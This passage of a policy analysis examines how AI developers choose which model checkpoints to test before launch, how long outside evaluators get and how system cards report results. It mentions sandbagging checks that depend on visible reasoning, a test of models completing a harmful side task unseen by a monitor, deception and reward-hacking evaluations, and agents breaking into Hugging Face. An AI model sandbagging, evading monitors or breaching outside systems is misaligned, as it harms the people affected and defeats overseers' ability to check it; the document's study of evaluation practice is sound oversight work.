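- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
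- Transluce will review the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after post-training or during it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on site to find out how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly).

Transluce's work could be especially useful for early testing, because repeating a test has little value if the test misses the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

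However, outside evaluators who can test some checkpoints still have less access than employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and that it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise, though he accepts that it may meet OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside evaluators.

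An embedded team could do much of its slow work before training ends, but these agreements alone do not make testing faster. Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months are fixed periods, and a model could launch before either team reports.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that goes further, requiring risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and limiting the speed of AI development. Such limits, like compulsory waiting periods, could reduce the commercial value of early testing.

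### Comparing promises with practice

A policy alone doesn't show whether the developer followed it, but Anthropic has published some evidence about its own compliance. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that a round of tests in 2024 finished three days after the three-month limit, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The missing techniques probably mattered more than the missed deadline, because a test without them can underestimate a model even if it happens on time. Under the current policy, an outside party reviews Anthropic's compliance about once a year, but the review covers only procedures, not whether the company's conclusions about risk were right.

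Promises that depend on the company's own judgment are the hardest to check. One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI research that doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

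Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the declaration, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Together they show that a company can meet a threshold in its policy without any checkpoint failing a test.

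METR had unusually good access, including to benchmark scores for unreleased models, for a related study of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating. Readers of the study saw much less because Anthropic "redacted a lot", as co-founder Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that this makes METR's work harder for others to check.

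## Which version was tested, according to developers' release documents

Company policies and laws largely let developers choose which checkpoint to test, and system cards are the main public record of those choices. A single card can contain dozens of results from several versions of a model, so readers need to know which version each result belongs to and, if it isn't the final version, why the developer thinks the result still applies to it.

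### Claude 3.7 Sonnet's six snapshots

Anthropic took a new approach with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, launched in February 2025, by running its tests for catastrophic risks throughout training. It wanted to see how dangerous capabilities developed and to find out early whether the tests worked with the model's new extended thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

The six snapshots were an early one, two helpful-only versions, two release candidates and the final model. Anthropic generally ran all its tests on each snapshot, in both standard and extended thinking modes where possible. It prioritized the later snapshots because they were more likely to resemble the model it would launch.

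Anthropic ran the automated tests during training and again on the final model. It ran the human uplift trials on an earlier snapshot and did not repeat them. The early rounds of automated tests probably saved time mainly by exposing problems with the tests before the launch depended on them.

No snapshot was the strongest in every field, so Anthropic used the highest scores that any snapshot had achieved. These scores went into the report for the people overseeing the launch: the chief executive, the officer responsible for the safety policy, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. The published card generally gives the final model's scores instead, so the public and the board saw somewhat different numbers.

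Suppose one snapshot scores 50% on biology and 40% on hacking, and another scores 42% and 55%. Under the highest-score rule, the report would show 50% and 55%, which describes a model more capable than either snapshot. Random variation between runs raises the figures further. If six snapshots were equally capable and each score had a typical random error of three percentage points, the highest of the six scores would be almost four points too high on average.

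This is a sensible bias for a developer trying to show that a model is not dangerous. It occasionally causes a false alarm, when the combined scores cross a threshold that no single snapshot reaches. The rule doesn't help if the final model improves in a way that its own tests miss. It also doesn't help with tests run on only one snapshot, such as the uplift trials, because there is no second score to compare.

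The rule suits capabilities better than behaviour. For behaviour, the final model's results matter most, because a report of the worst behaviour of any snapshot would include faults the developer had since fixed. Anthropic, for example, believes it fixed faults that Apollo Research found in an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.

### Carrying the uplift results over to the final model

Anthropic inferred that the trial results also applied to the final model, because its automated scores fell within the distribution of the earlier snapshot's scores. This inference is reasonable but depends on several assumptions.

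The automated tests have to measure what makes a model useful to an amateur. Someone planning an attack may ask vague questions, misread the answers and overlook a mistake. How much the model helps depends on whether it answers at all, detects the confusion and explains things at the right level. Post-training shapes these behaviors, so a late round of it could make the model better at teaching an amateur without raising its score on a multiple-choice virology test.

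*Mind the Mitigation Gap* shows that models with similar knowledge can differ widely in their willingness to help with dangerous requests. The researchers gave several public models chemistry questions, then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to build a weapon. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, each answered between 70% and 75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A test of knowledge alone would have rated them roughly equal. Because these are separate models, the difference in compliance may be larger than a late change to a single model would produce.

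A model's score may also barely change when its ability rises if it already answers almost every question correctly, or almost none. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on that family of models, says that two of Google's older sets of hacking tasks had become too easy and a third was still too hard, so together they showed little about how Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0. A newer set, designed around specific attack skills, showed significant gains at every level of difficulty. A confirmation test built from the older tasks could have missed this improvement.

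The range of acceptable scores also has to be narrow. A snapshot's score varies from run to run, and if it varies a lot, a much more capable model could still score within the range. Anthropic doesn't say how wide the range is in its explanation of the check.

Anthropic's decision is well supported largely because the trial result was far from the danger level. None of the participants' plans would have worked, and Anthropic judged the model well below the threshold for stricter protections. A modest gain later in training would probably not have changed that conclusion. But Anthropic thought there was a substantial chance that its next model would need those protections. The same check would be much weaker evidence for a model close to the threshold, because a small error could reverse the decision.

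Developers could test the inference by running both the automated tests and an uplift trial on several snapshots, then checking whether the scores predict how much each snapshot helps people. This would be expensive and would use up the time the shortcut is meant to save. Comparing past models would be cheaper. Anthropic ran a virology uplift trial for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. However, those models differ more than two late snapshots of one model usually do, so a good match between scores and uplift would be weak evidence about small changes.

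### How Anthropic's later cards describe the versions

Anthropic similarly tested several versions of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. These were snapshots that had received safety training, helpful-only snapshots and the final release candidate. On tasks that required a series of actions, Anthropic ran each snapshot more than once. It again found that different snapshots were strongest in different fields, and it included every snapshot's scores in its assessment.

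Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card generally gives the final model's scores, as the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card did, but many of its results for dangerous capabilities now come from whichever snapshot scored highest. This helps readers who want an upper estimate of the danger. To see how much the last stage of training changed the model, readers would need the final model's score as well as the earlier one.

Anthropic also mixed versions when it checked for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). According to its description, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic had a model search a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from the dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. The transcripts came from two partially trained snapshots, the final model, and a helpful-only version.

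A mixed sample can show whether the test results as a whole are trustworthy, which matters if the highest score might come from any snapshot. It provides less evidence about the model that customers use. If the four versions contributed equally, only about 250 transcripts came from the final model. If that model sandbagged in 1% of transcripts, there would be about an 8% chance that none of the 250 contained an example, whereas a sample of 1,000 from the final model would almost certainly include some.

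thezvi's main objection has nothing to do with the mixture. The check can find sandbagging only if the model reveals it in its visible reasoning. Anthropic considers it unlikely that a model would sandbag and never mention it, but thezvi doubts that this will remain true of more capable models. If he is right, running the check on the final model alone would not solve the problem.

A precise label for the weights does not fully describe what a developer tested, because results also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well on one automated test of AI research skills with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. A tester who changed the scaffold between an early checkpoint and the final model could easily mistake the effect of the new scaffold for the effect of training.

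Human judgement is even harder to link to one version, because people form impressions of a model over days or weeks of work and may use more than one snapshot in that time. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores at which Anthropic could no longer easily rule out the next level of danger in AI research, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could fully replace a junior remote researcher.

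Anthropic used simpler wording for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, stating that all results come from the final snapshot with its safeguards in place unless otherwise noted. The exceptions are significant and include some behaviour Anthropic saw in earlier snapshots, as well as tests of dangerous capabilities on a helpful-only version. Staff had also been using an early version for real work since February, after a 24-hour review.

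Anthropic uses the same default for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. In its general account of how it assesses risk, Anthropic says it tests several snapshots and bases its decision on the release candidates and on trends during training, but it does not mention the highest score. A trend could be more informative than a single maximum, since a score that rises with every snapshot gives reason to expect further gains. But Anthropic does not explain how much weight it gives to a trend, so an outsider cannot reproduce its decision.

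If a developer has already put the relevant protections in place, an early result that was slightly too low would do little harm, because the model would launch with them anyway. Anthropic says in the Opus 4.8 card that it may then go into less detail about whether a model has crossed the threshold. An outdated result is more dangerous when the developer uses it to justify leaving protections out.

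### From one model to the next

By late 2026 Anthropic was also applying conclusions about one model to another. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach the company's higher danger thresholds for chemical and biological weapons or for automated research. Because Claude Sonnet 5.5 is less capable on most tests, Anthropic concluded that it does not reach them either. On the company's combined capability index, Opus 5.5 scored 169.12 and Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93.

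Anthropic used similar reasoning for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October. Because Haiku was not at the frontier, Anthropic ran only automated tests of its chemical and biological abilities and skipped those that need experts or volunteers. Skipping these tests can save more time than testing a checkpoint early, because they are the slowest.

The argument works well if a model that is weaker overall is also weaker at every dangerous skill. Haiku 5.5 was a partial exception. In one part of a test, it outscored two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, at predicting how RNA sequences behave. In the second part, it struggled to design new sequences from its predictions, and Anthropic still judged it to be below the threshold. That conclusion would have been harder to defend without the design results.

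Anthropic does not extend this reasoning to behaviour, because a less capable model can still act in ways the company did not intend. It therefore tested Haiku's behaviour separately. In one test, the model had to carry out a harmful side task without being caught by an automated monitor that could not read its reasoning. Haiku succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 49%. Haiku's rate was low partly because it often declined to try, which nobody could have predicted from its capability score.

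### OpenAI's o1 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system card for its reasoning model o1 covers a near-final checkpoint and the version released on December 5, 2024. OpenAI ran its tests for catastrophic risks on the checkpoint, and outside red-teamers also worked on that version. The company ran more routine safety tests on the released version. It described the differences between the two as incremental post-training improvements and judged that the checkpoint's results still applied.

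Anthropic compared scores to make its case for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whereas OpenAI described what it had changed. The changes may have been "incremental", but a small amount of training can have a large effect on some tasks. For instance, a model that follows instructions slightly better may finish many more long tasks, because a single badly formatted command can ruin an attempt. OpenAI could have made its argument much stronger by repeating a few of the automated danger tests on the released version and publishing both sets of scores.

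thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, goes further and argues that there was no proper system card for o1 at all, apart from the reports on outside red-teaming. He thinks that OpenAI may have failed to test the released model in many of the ways that people rely on to show that it is safe. The title overstates the problem, because the routine safety tests did cover the release. But he is right about the tests that mattered most for catastrophic risk.

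He also complains that o1 did so unreasonably badly on many of the danger tests that he would not take them seriously as assessments. If he is right, OpenAI had not got the model to show its full abilities, and the same tests would have given misleading results on the December 5 version too.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* ranks OpenAI as the most transparent of the developers compared, because OpenAI published danger scores for o1 from both before and after it added protections. Readers of the o1 card can learn a lot about the effect of the protections but little about that of the last weeks of training.

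OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out almost two years later, with the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. By then, OpenAI had introduced alignment tests that a version of Astra must pass before staff can use it, followed by a period of restricted use. The company mentions more than one Astra checkpoint, but neither its safety overview nor its account of the training identifies which one produced the results.

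OpenAI also kept revising the card after launch. On September 9 it clarified which of the alignment tests it had built after training. On September 22 it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions, because the earlier runs had been misconfigured. It also added Astra's scores on the new versions of some alignment tests it had updated by then.

These revisions are a good sign of care, but they show that the tests can change as well as the model. An early score and a late score are comparable only if the questions, marking and settings stayed the same. The model cannot have trained on a test built after training, but the developer will have no early results from that test unless it runs the test on saved checkpoints. This takes computing power but does not delay the launch, and it would show when a fault first appeared.

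### Gemini 2.5 Pro's dated versions

Google labels its preview models by date, which makes it easier to see how old a result is. The technical report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published in June 2025, includes results from at least three versions:

- Google ran its own tests of stealth and situational awareness (whether a model understands and can use the details of its own setting) on the preview of March 25.
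- Outside testers had the preview of May 6 for "a number of weeks".
- The table of dangerous-capability results covers versions "up to" June 5, while the text next to it refers to versions up to June 17.

The last two dates may refer to the same weights under different labels, but this is unclear from the report. If June 17 is correct, the stealth tests used a version 12 weeks older than the newest one, and the outside tests used a version six weeks older. Google states that the outside groups did not test the final candidate and explains that it wanted their findings early.

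Giving outside testers an early version was a reasonable use of the time, because Google could still act on what they found. They tested areas from cyberattacks to radicalisation. But Google's account of their work describes no later check that their results held for the final model.

One outside group tested the May version for deception and sabotage. It judged the model about as able to scheme as other models and did not think it could cause catastrophic harm. Google supports this with its own stealth and awareness tests of the older March version, which never succeeded at eight of the 11 awareness tasks. The two sets of results agree, but neither covers the model that Google launched.

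Google's general reason for relying on earlier results is that its alert thresholds are set below the dangerous levels. This safety margin works only if capability grows gradually. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, after solving six of the 12 hardest tasks in the newer set. Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach the dangerous level, so it began to test more often and sped up work on protections. No model reached that level in the extra tests.

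This gives Google a clear rule for when an old result is good enough, which OpenAI's description of the changes to o1 did not. A result well below the alert threshold is accepted until the next round of testing, while one above it means more tests are needed. However, the rule depends on the size of the margin and is much less useful for behaviour, because a late round of training can make a model more deceptive or more willing to help an attacker without a score gradually rising first.

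### Comparing the release documents

The table covers the five models whose developers explained most clearly which versions they tested. A default such as "final model unless stated" shows which version produced most of the results, but it does not mean that the developer repeated every earlier test on that version.

| Model | Versions tested | What the developer repeated on the final model | Reason given for carrying results over |
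|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1, December 2024 | Near-final checkpoint and December 5 release | Routine safety tests, but not the main danger tests or outside red-teaming | The late changes were incremental |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Six snapshots | Automated tests, but not the uplift trials | Automated scores were within the earlier snapshot's distribution |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | Dated previews from March to June | Unclear for the internal danger tests; not the outside tests | Capability should not jump past the safety margin between rounds |
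| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Several safety-trained and helpful-only snapshots, and the final candidate | Most tests, but many danger scores come from the best snapshot | The highest score is a cautious estimate |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Several snapshots | Tests are on the final model unless stated | Release candidates and trends during training both inform the decision |

Developers most clearly ran slow tests involving people only on an earlier version. Anthropic did this with its uplift trials, and OpenAI and Google did it with outside testing. Repeating these tests would delay a launch the most, so the pattern fits the aim of saving time. Automated scores are also least able to replace these tests.

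### What developers leave out

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that grades AI companies on safety, checks whether each company ran its final round of biological and chemical safety tests on the same version that it released. In an edition of its grades covering models from 2025, the institute appears to credit Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai with doing so. It does not credit Google, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

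The indicator is a poor measure of test quality, because a company could meet the standard by testing the right version with a few easy questions. Z.ai receives credit for its model GLM-4.6, although the institute found no mention of tests for cyberattacks, automated AI research or deception. Google does not receive credit, even though it published detailed methods and scores for all three.

A missing credit also does not prove that a company tested the wrong version. Meta said it had run expert-designed tests of whether Llama 4 could help people use such weapons, but it did not disclose their methods or scope. It may have tested the final model thoroughly, but outsiders cannot check.

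Developers also differ in how they describe the protections on the version they tested. Anthropic did not clearly define the "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that it tested, according to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. For Llama 3.1, Meta said only that it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious users could do. DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1.

Whether safeguards are on during a test can change what the result means, even when the model's weights are the same. Claude Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's cyber tests with its safeguards off, but the two performed about equally with safeguards on. A reader who saw only the results with safeguards on might conclude that the new model had gained no skill.

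### The limits of self-reporting

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies describing their own work. Outsiders usually can't check a claim that a score belongs to the final snapshot, because developers do not publish the weights of their leading closed models or a full log of their test runs. A company may also change the model after launch, so that the release document describes a version customers no longer use.

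Developers can also make honest mistakes about which model produced an output. The day after Anthropic published the card for Claude Mythos Preview, it removed a quotation that it had attributed to that model but that had come from Claude Opus 4.6. The error was harmless, and Anthropic disclosed it. Two snapshots of the same model are even easier to confuse than two different models.

Selective reporting is a more serious problem. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed its check against the earlier snapshot. If a final model failed such a check, the developer might repeat the slow tests and publish only the new results, leaving the failure out of the system card. Readers therefore cannot count the passed checks in system cards to learn how often late changes overturn an early result. In the worked example of time saved, the chance that late changes matter (v) and the sensitivity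 of the confirmation test (s) remain guesses.

Developers could reduce this uncertainty without revealing dangerous details. For each important test, they could publish the checkpoint, the date, the protections in place, and the scores of both the early and final versions, including cases where the scores differed. An outside evaluator with access to the company's logs could then check the published entries against them.

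## What dates and testers' accounts show about time for testing

Outsiders cannot see developers' test logs, so they estimate how long testing takes from launch dates, the few other dates that companies publish, and what testers tell journalists. These sources suggest that outside testers now often get only days or a few weeks with a new model. The reason is harder to establish, because a developer can launch soon after training ends either by testing checkpoints during training or by testing less.

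### The Financial Times report on OpenAI

In April 2025 Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the newspaper that the tests had become less thorough, with too little time and too few resources to find and reduce risks. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) repeated the main claim, and Goldbach's blog post *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (2025) reproduces the Financial Times article at length.

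Testers had six months with GPT-4 before OpenAI launched it in 2023. Some testers of o3, a reasoning model, had less than a week before OpenAI hoped to launch it. One o3 tester called the hurry "reckless" and thought OpenAI wanted to release the model faster because demand had grown.

Someone who had tested GPT-4 added that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. A test lasting one week, or the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate, would have ended long before then. o3's testers may not have needed two months, though, because GPT-4's testers had few established methods and may have spent much of the time working out what to look for. Checking a new model for a capability already found in another can be quick, but testers don't have that shortcut for a capability nobody has seen before.

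The drop from six months to a week probably overstates the change. It compares the whole testing period for one model with the shortest period any tester had for another. OpenAI was probably also improving GPT-4 and building a product around it during those six months, so testing may not have delayed the launch.

The sources also complained that OpenAI ran safety tests on checkpoints and then updated the model to improve its performance and capabilities. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it "bad practice" to release a model that differs from the one the company evaluated.

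The other concerned tests that OpenAI had largely left out. It had committed to building customised versions of its models to see how much harm a determined person could do with them. For example, it might fine-tune a model on virology data and test whether it could help make a virus more transmissible. According to the article, OpenAI had done this only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that skipping such tests could lead developers to underestimate the worst risks. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* notes that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini mentions a biological task that GPT-4o could solve after fine-tuning, but gives no such result for any newer model.

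Eight sources is a good number for a story about one company's internal practice. But most of them were anonymous, and people unhappy with a company's testing have more reason to talk to a reporter than people satisfied with it.

Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites a similar complaint reported in 2024, that OpenAI sent out invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before its safety team had run the tests. "We basically failed at the process," a source said. If that account is right, OpenAI chose the launch date first and testing had to fit into the time left.

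### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told the Financial Times that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly by automating tests. It described the checkpoints it had tested as "basically identical" to the models it launched. It said that there was no agreed recipe for methods such as fine-tuning, but that it was confident its own methods were the best it could do and that it described them openly in its reports. It also said that it tested its models thoroughly and reduced their risks, especially the catastrophic ones. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

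The point about automation is plausible, since automated tests are quick and easy to repeat. But automation doesn't explain why people who probe a model by hand had less time, or why tests on customised models were missing. People familiar with those tests said they were expensive because they required outside experts, special datasets, engineers' time and computing power.

Automating work to save time can make the results worse. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. Mother Jones reports that they had two days on site at first and six in total, after two more invitations. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.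 Automation should work better in tests before launch, where the questions are more standard than in an incident inquiry. But this case suggests that a team can use automation to finish on time and still be unsure of its findings.

The claim about checkpoints is harder to assess. The Financial Times described the later updates as improvements to performance and capabilities, which doesn't sound like "basically identical". Both descriptions could be accurate if the improvements were small or had nothing to do with dangerous skills.

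OpenAI's two main points are also slightly in tension, because a checkpoint almost identical to the final model probably comes too late in training to leave much time for testing.

### How long outside testers get

The testing times that miclchen collected for recent models ranged from three working days to about three weeks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5.

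According to the paper, testers with one to three weeks can try basic prompts, run existing benchmarks and find the obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design a new test, adapt an old one to the model, build the software that lets it attempt long tasks, or repeat a test that went wrong. A low score may then mean only that testers didn't have time to draw out the model's full abilities. A short testing period can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because testers can't go back and check a surprising result.

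Charnock and colleagues favour longer testing periods but say the model may change significantly during the 20 business days before launch. Outside testers could then spend four weeks on a version too different from the one customers get, as a developer can when it tests early.

I think most testers would do better with a late checkpoint for several weeks and the final model for the last few days than with only the final model for one week. They could design and debug their tests on the checkpoint, then repeat the most important ones on the final model. The paper classifies testing on checkpoints as a form of black-box access, in which testers send questions and read the answers but cannot look inside the model. This suggests that the arrangement need not expose many more of a company's secrets. The company would still need staff to support the testers for longer.

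The paper proposes three levels of access, which depend on how much is at stake:

- For a minor update or a low-risk model, black-box access and a little information about the model may be enough.
- For a significant jump in capability, testers should have grey-box access, meaning a limited view of the model's internal workings and the ability to fine-tune it.
- For a step change, or when the decision to launch depends on the result, they should have white-box access, meaning a full view of those workings and comprehensive information.

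The levels are meant to define the "appropriate" access that the EU code calls for but doesn't explain. The paper also suggests that companies adopt standard procedures and appoint one person to coordinate with outside testers so that both sides spend less time negotiating, which could save days without shortening any test.

Testers with little time can also draw on the company's own work. In 2025 METR obtained a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The statement is useful if OpenAI's staff had tested the model for much longer than METR, but readers have to trust the company on the question that an outside test is supposed to check.

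It is often unclear which version outside testers had. The developers of o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro say outside testers had earlier versions. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government organisations. Results in its system card come from the final snapshot by default, so those groups' results should too. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* names the AI Security Institute, METR and an organisation called Frontier Design as testers, but does not give the version they used or how long they had it.

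Apollo Research's four months inside OpenAI will be different, because the agreement explicitly includes training checkpoints. According to thezvi, one of the four claims Apollo will examine is that training gave models no incentive to work against their developers. Testers would find that hard to judge from a finished model alone, however long they had it.

### A table of dates

Developers rarely announce when training ended, so the date of a model's first known use is often the best available substitute. The table gives the dates and access times for models from 2023 to late 2026. A dash marks a missing figure.

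| Model | Earliest known use before launch | Time that outside testers had | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | — | Six months | March 2023 |
| OpenAI o3 | — | Less than a week for some | Planned for mid-April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | — | A week or less | September 2025 |
| GPT-5 | — | About three weeks (METR) | August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | — | Three working days (AI Security Institute) | February 2026 |
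| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, by staff | — | 7 April 2026, to selected partners |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 1 August 2026, inside OpenAI | — | 3 September 2026, to selected organisations at first |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | — | — | 9 November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By 2 November 2026, by some customers (unconfirmed) | — | 17 November 2026 |

Mythos Preview is the only model in the table whose developer has published both a date for internal use and a release date. The two dates are 42 days apart. Anthropic describes the version that staff received on 24 February as an early one, so at least some training came later, and any tests on the final snapshot must have taken less than 42 days. During the same period, staff were using the model for their work, and Anthropic decided that the model's hacking skills were too dangerous for a general release. Anthropic also had to arrange access for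 the partners, which maintain important software and may use the model only for cybersecurity.

The 24-hour review was the first that Anthropic had held before internal use, and the company used it to look for signs that the model might damage its own systems. The time for testing before the main danger begins was one day if that danger starts when staff put the model to work, or up to six weeks if it starts when the model reaches customers.

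For Astra, the interval was at least 33 days. On 1 August, Willison (2026), a software developer whose blog is widely read, noted that OpenAI had used an internal version of the model on ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. The interval may have been longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) charts daily spending on coding agents, programs that write and run code on their own, by the company's median researcher. This rose from roughly $150 in July to about $600 in August. In a later post, Willison (2026) guessed that the rise began when staff gained access to Astra. That guess is reasonable, but researchers may also have had better tools or found more uses for the agents.

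Astra's 33 days also overlap with training. OpenAI was still running reinforcement learning on Astra-class models in August, under new security restrictions that slowed the work. Some of the delay before launch therefore came from making training safer rather than from testing a completed model.

Even the date of a launch can be uncertain. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow "in the coming days". TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which supplies the two November dates in the table, puts the release of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November. But *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026), published on 2 November by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), says Carbon had come out a few days before that. One source may be counting a preview and the other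 a full release. The two dates are more than a week apart, which is longer than some of o3's testers had with the model.

The evidence for early use of GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the same Phoenix article, which describes a billing statement posted online by a user of OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The statement attributed 19.8% of that person's usage to the unreleased model. If the statement is genuine, some customers were using the model at least 15 days before its launch. I would not put much weight on it. The article also predicted that Anthropic's next models would be Fable 5.5 and Mythos 5.5, but a week later Anthropic launched version 5.2 of each.

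### Less testing or earlier testing

Suppose two developers plan the same six weeks of tests. One runs the full set on a late checkpoint during training, then spends a week confirming the results on the final model. The other cancels everything except a week of automated tests. Both launch one week after training ends, so an outsider who has only the dates can't tell which developer ran the full set.

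To tell earlier testing from reduced testing, we would need to know when each test began, which checkpoint it used and how much work people put into it. Testers' accounts include a little of this information. Those from OpenAI in 2025 suggest mainly that it tested less. The sources complained about resources and thoroughness as well as time, and an early start can't explain the missing tests on customised models. OpenAI's use of checkpoints shows that it did some of its testing before the model was final. My best guess is that the company was doing both, but there is too little evidence to say how much of the time saved came from each.

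There is no comparable set of leaks about Anthropic or Google. Anthropic's own staff had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 for longer than outside testers did, so the outsiders' short access periods are a poor measure of total testing. The length of outside access still matters, because outside testers have less to gain from an early launch than the company's employees do.

A long interval before launch does not prove that testing was good, because a company may spend the time on other launch work or test the model badly.

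### Why launch is becoming a weaker yardstick

All of these measurements end at launch, but companies now do large amounts of work with models long before then. The clearest case comes from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, which announces what OpenAI says is a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. The company used an unreleased model that it considered significantly more capable than Astra and that had been in training only since 28 August.

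OpenAI began the effort on 1 September, four days into that training. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) gives the same date but relies on OpenAI's account. OpenAI ran many copies of the model as agents, which could execute code and read a stored copy of the internet. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent each other 4.9 million messages across all the problems they attempted.

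Pretraining a leading model normally takes much longer than four days, so 28 August probably marks the start of post-training on an existing model. The four days would then cover only post-training.

OpenAI calls the exercise an evaluation and says it used the same monitoring and isolation as in its other evaluations of frontier models. It was more than a test in the usual sense, because the agents produced research that the company wanted and then published. But it was not general internal use, since there is no sign that ordinary employees had access. When a further-trained version became available partway through, OpenAI switched the agents to it, so any safety test on the first version would have been out of date before the work was finished.

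Using a model before launch can reveal faults as well as create risks. In mid-2026 OpenAI reported that limited, monitored use of another unreleased model, built to work alone for very long periods, had exposed unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had missed. A developer might therefore count some internal use as testing, although Hobbhahn's warning about harm before launch applies to that use too.

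A proposal by annawang would set aside time for testing by requiring developers to wait before using a model internally. A developer would send an outside auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact set of weights. For a fixed number of days after that, it could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The developer could keep training in the meantime, but each new checkpoint would have its own wait.

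Under a 10-day rule, OpenAI could not have started using even the first checkpoint of its new model before 7 September, two days after the agents finished the proof. The version that replaced it partway through would have had to wait even longer. OpenAI might have argued that the whole exercise was an evaluation and therefore exempt, so the rule would need a strict definition of safety testing. The filings would also give an auditor a dated record of each checkpoint that a company puts to use, which outsiders now lack, but they would not show how much testing the company did while it waited.

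## How well a checkpoint's score predicts the final model's

OpenAI described the checkpoints it had tested as "basically identical" to the models it launched. Outsiders can't check this for OpenAI's models, but researchers have measured how scores change while open models train. Most of these studies use ordinary benchmarks, such as maths problems, programming tasks and general-knowledge questions. Their results help in designing a confirmation test, but these benchmarks don't measure dangerous skills in biology or hacking, where a mistake would matter most.

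### How much neighbouring checkpoints differ

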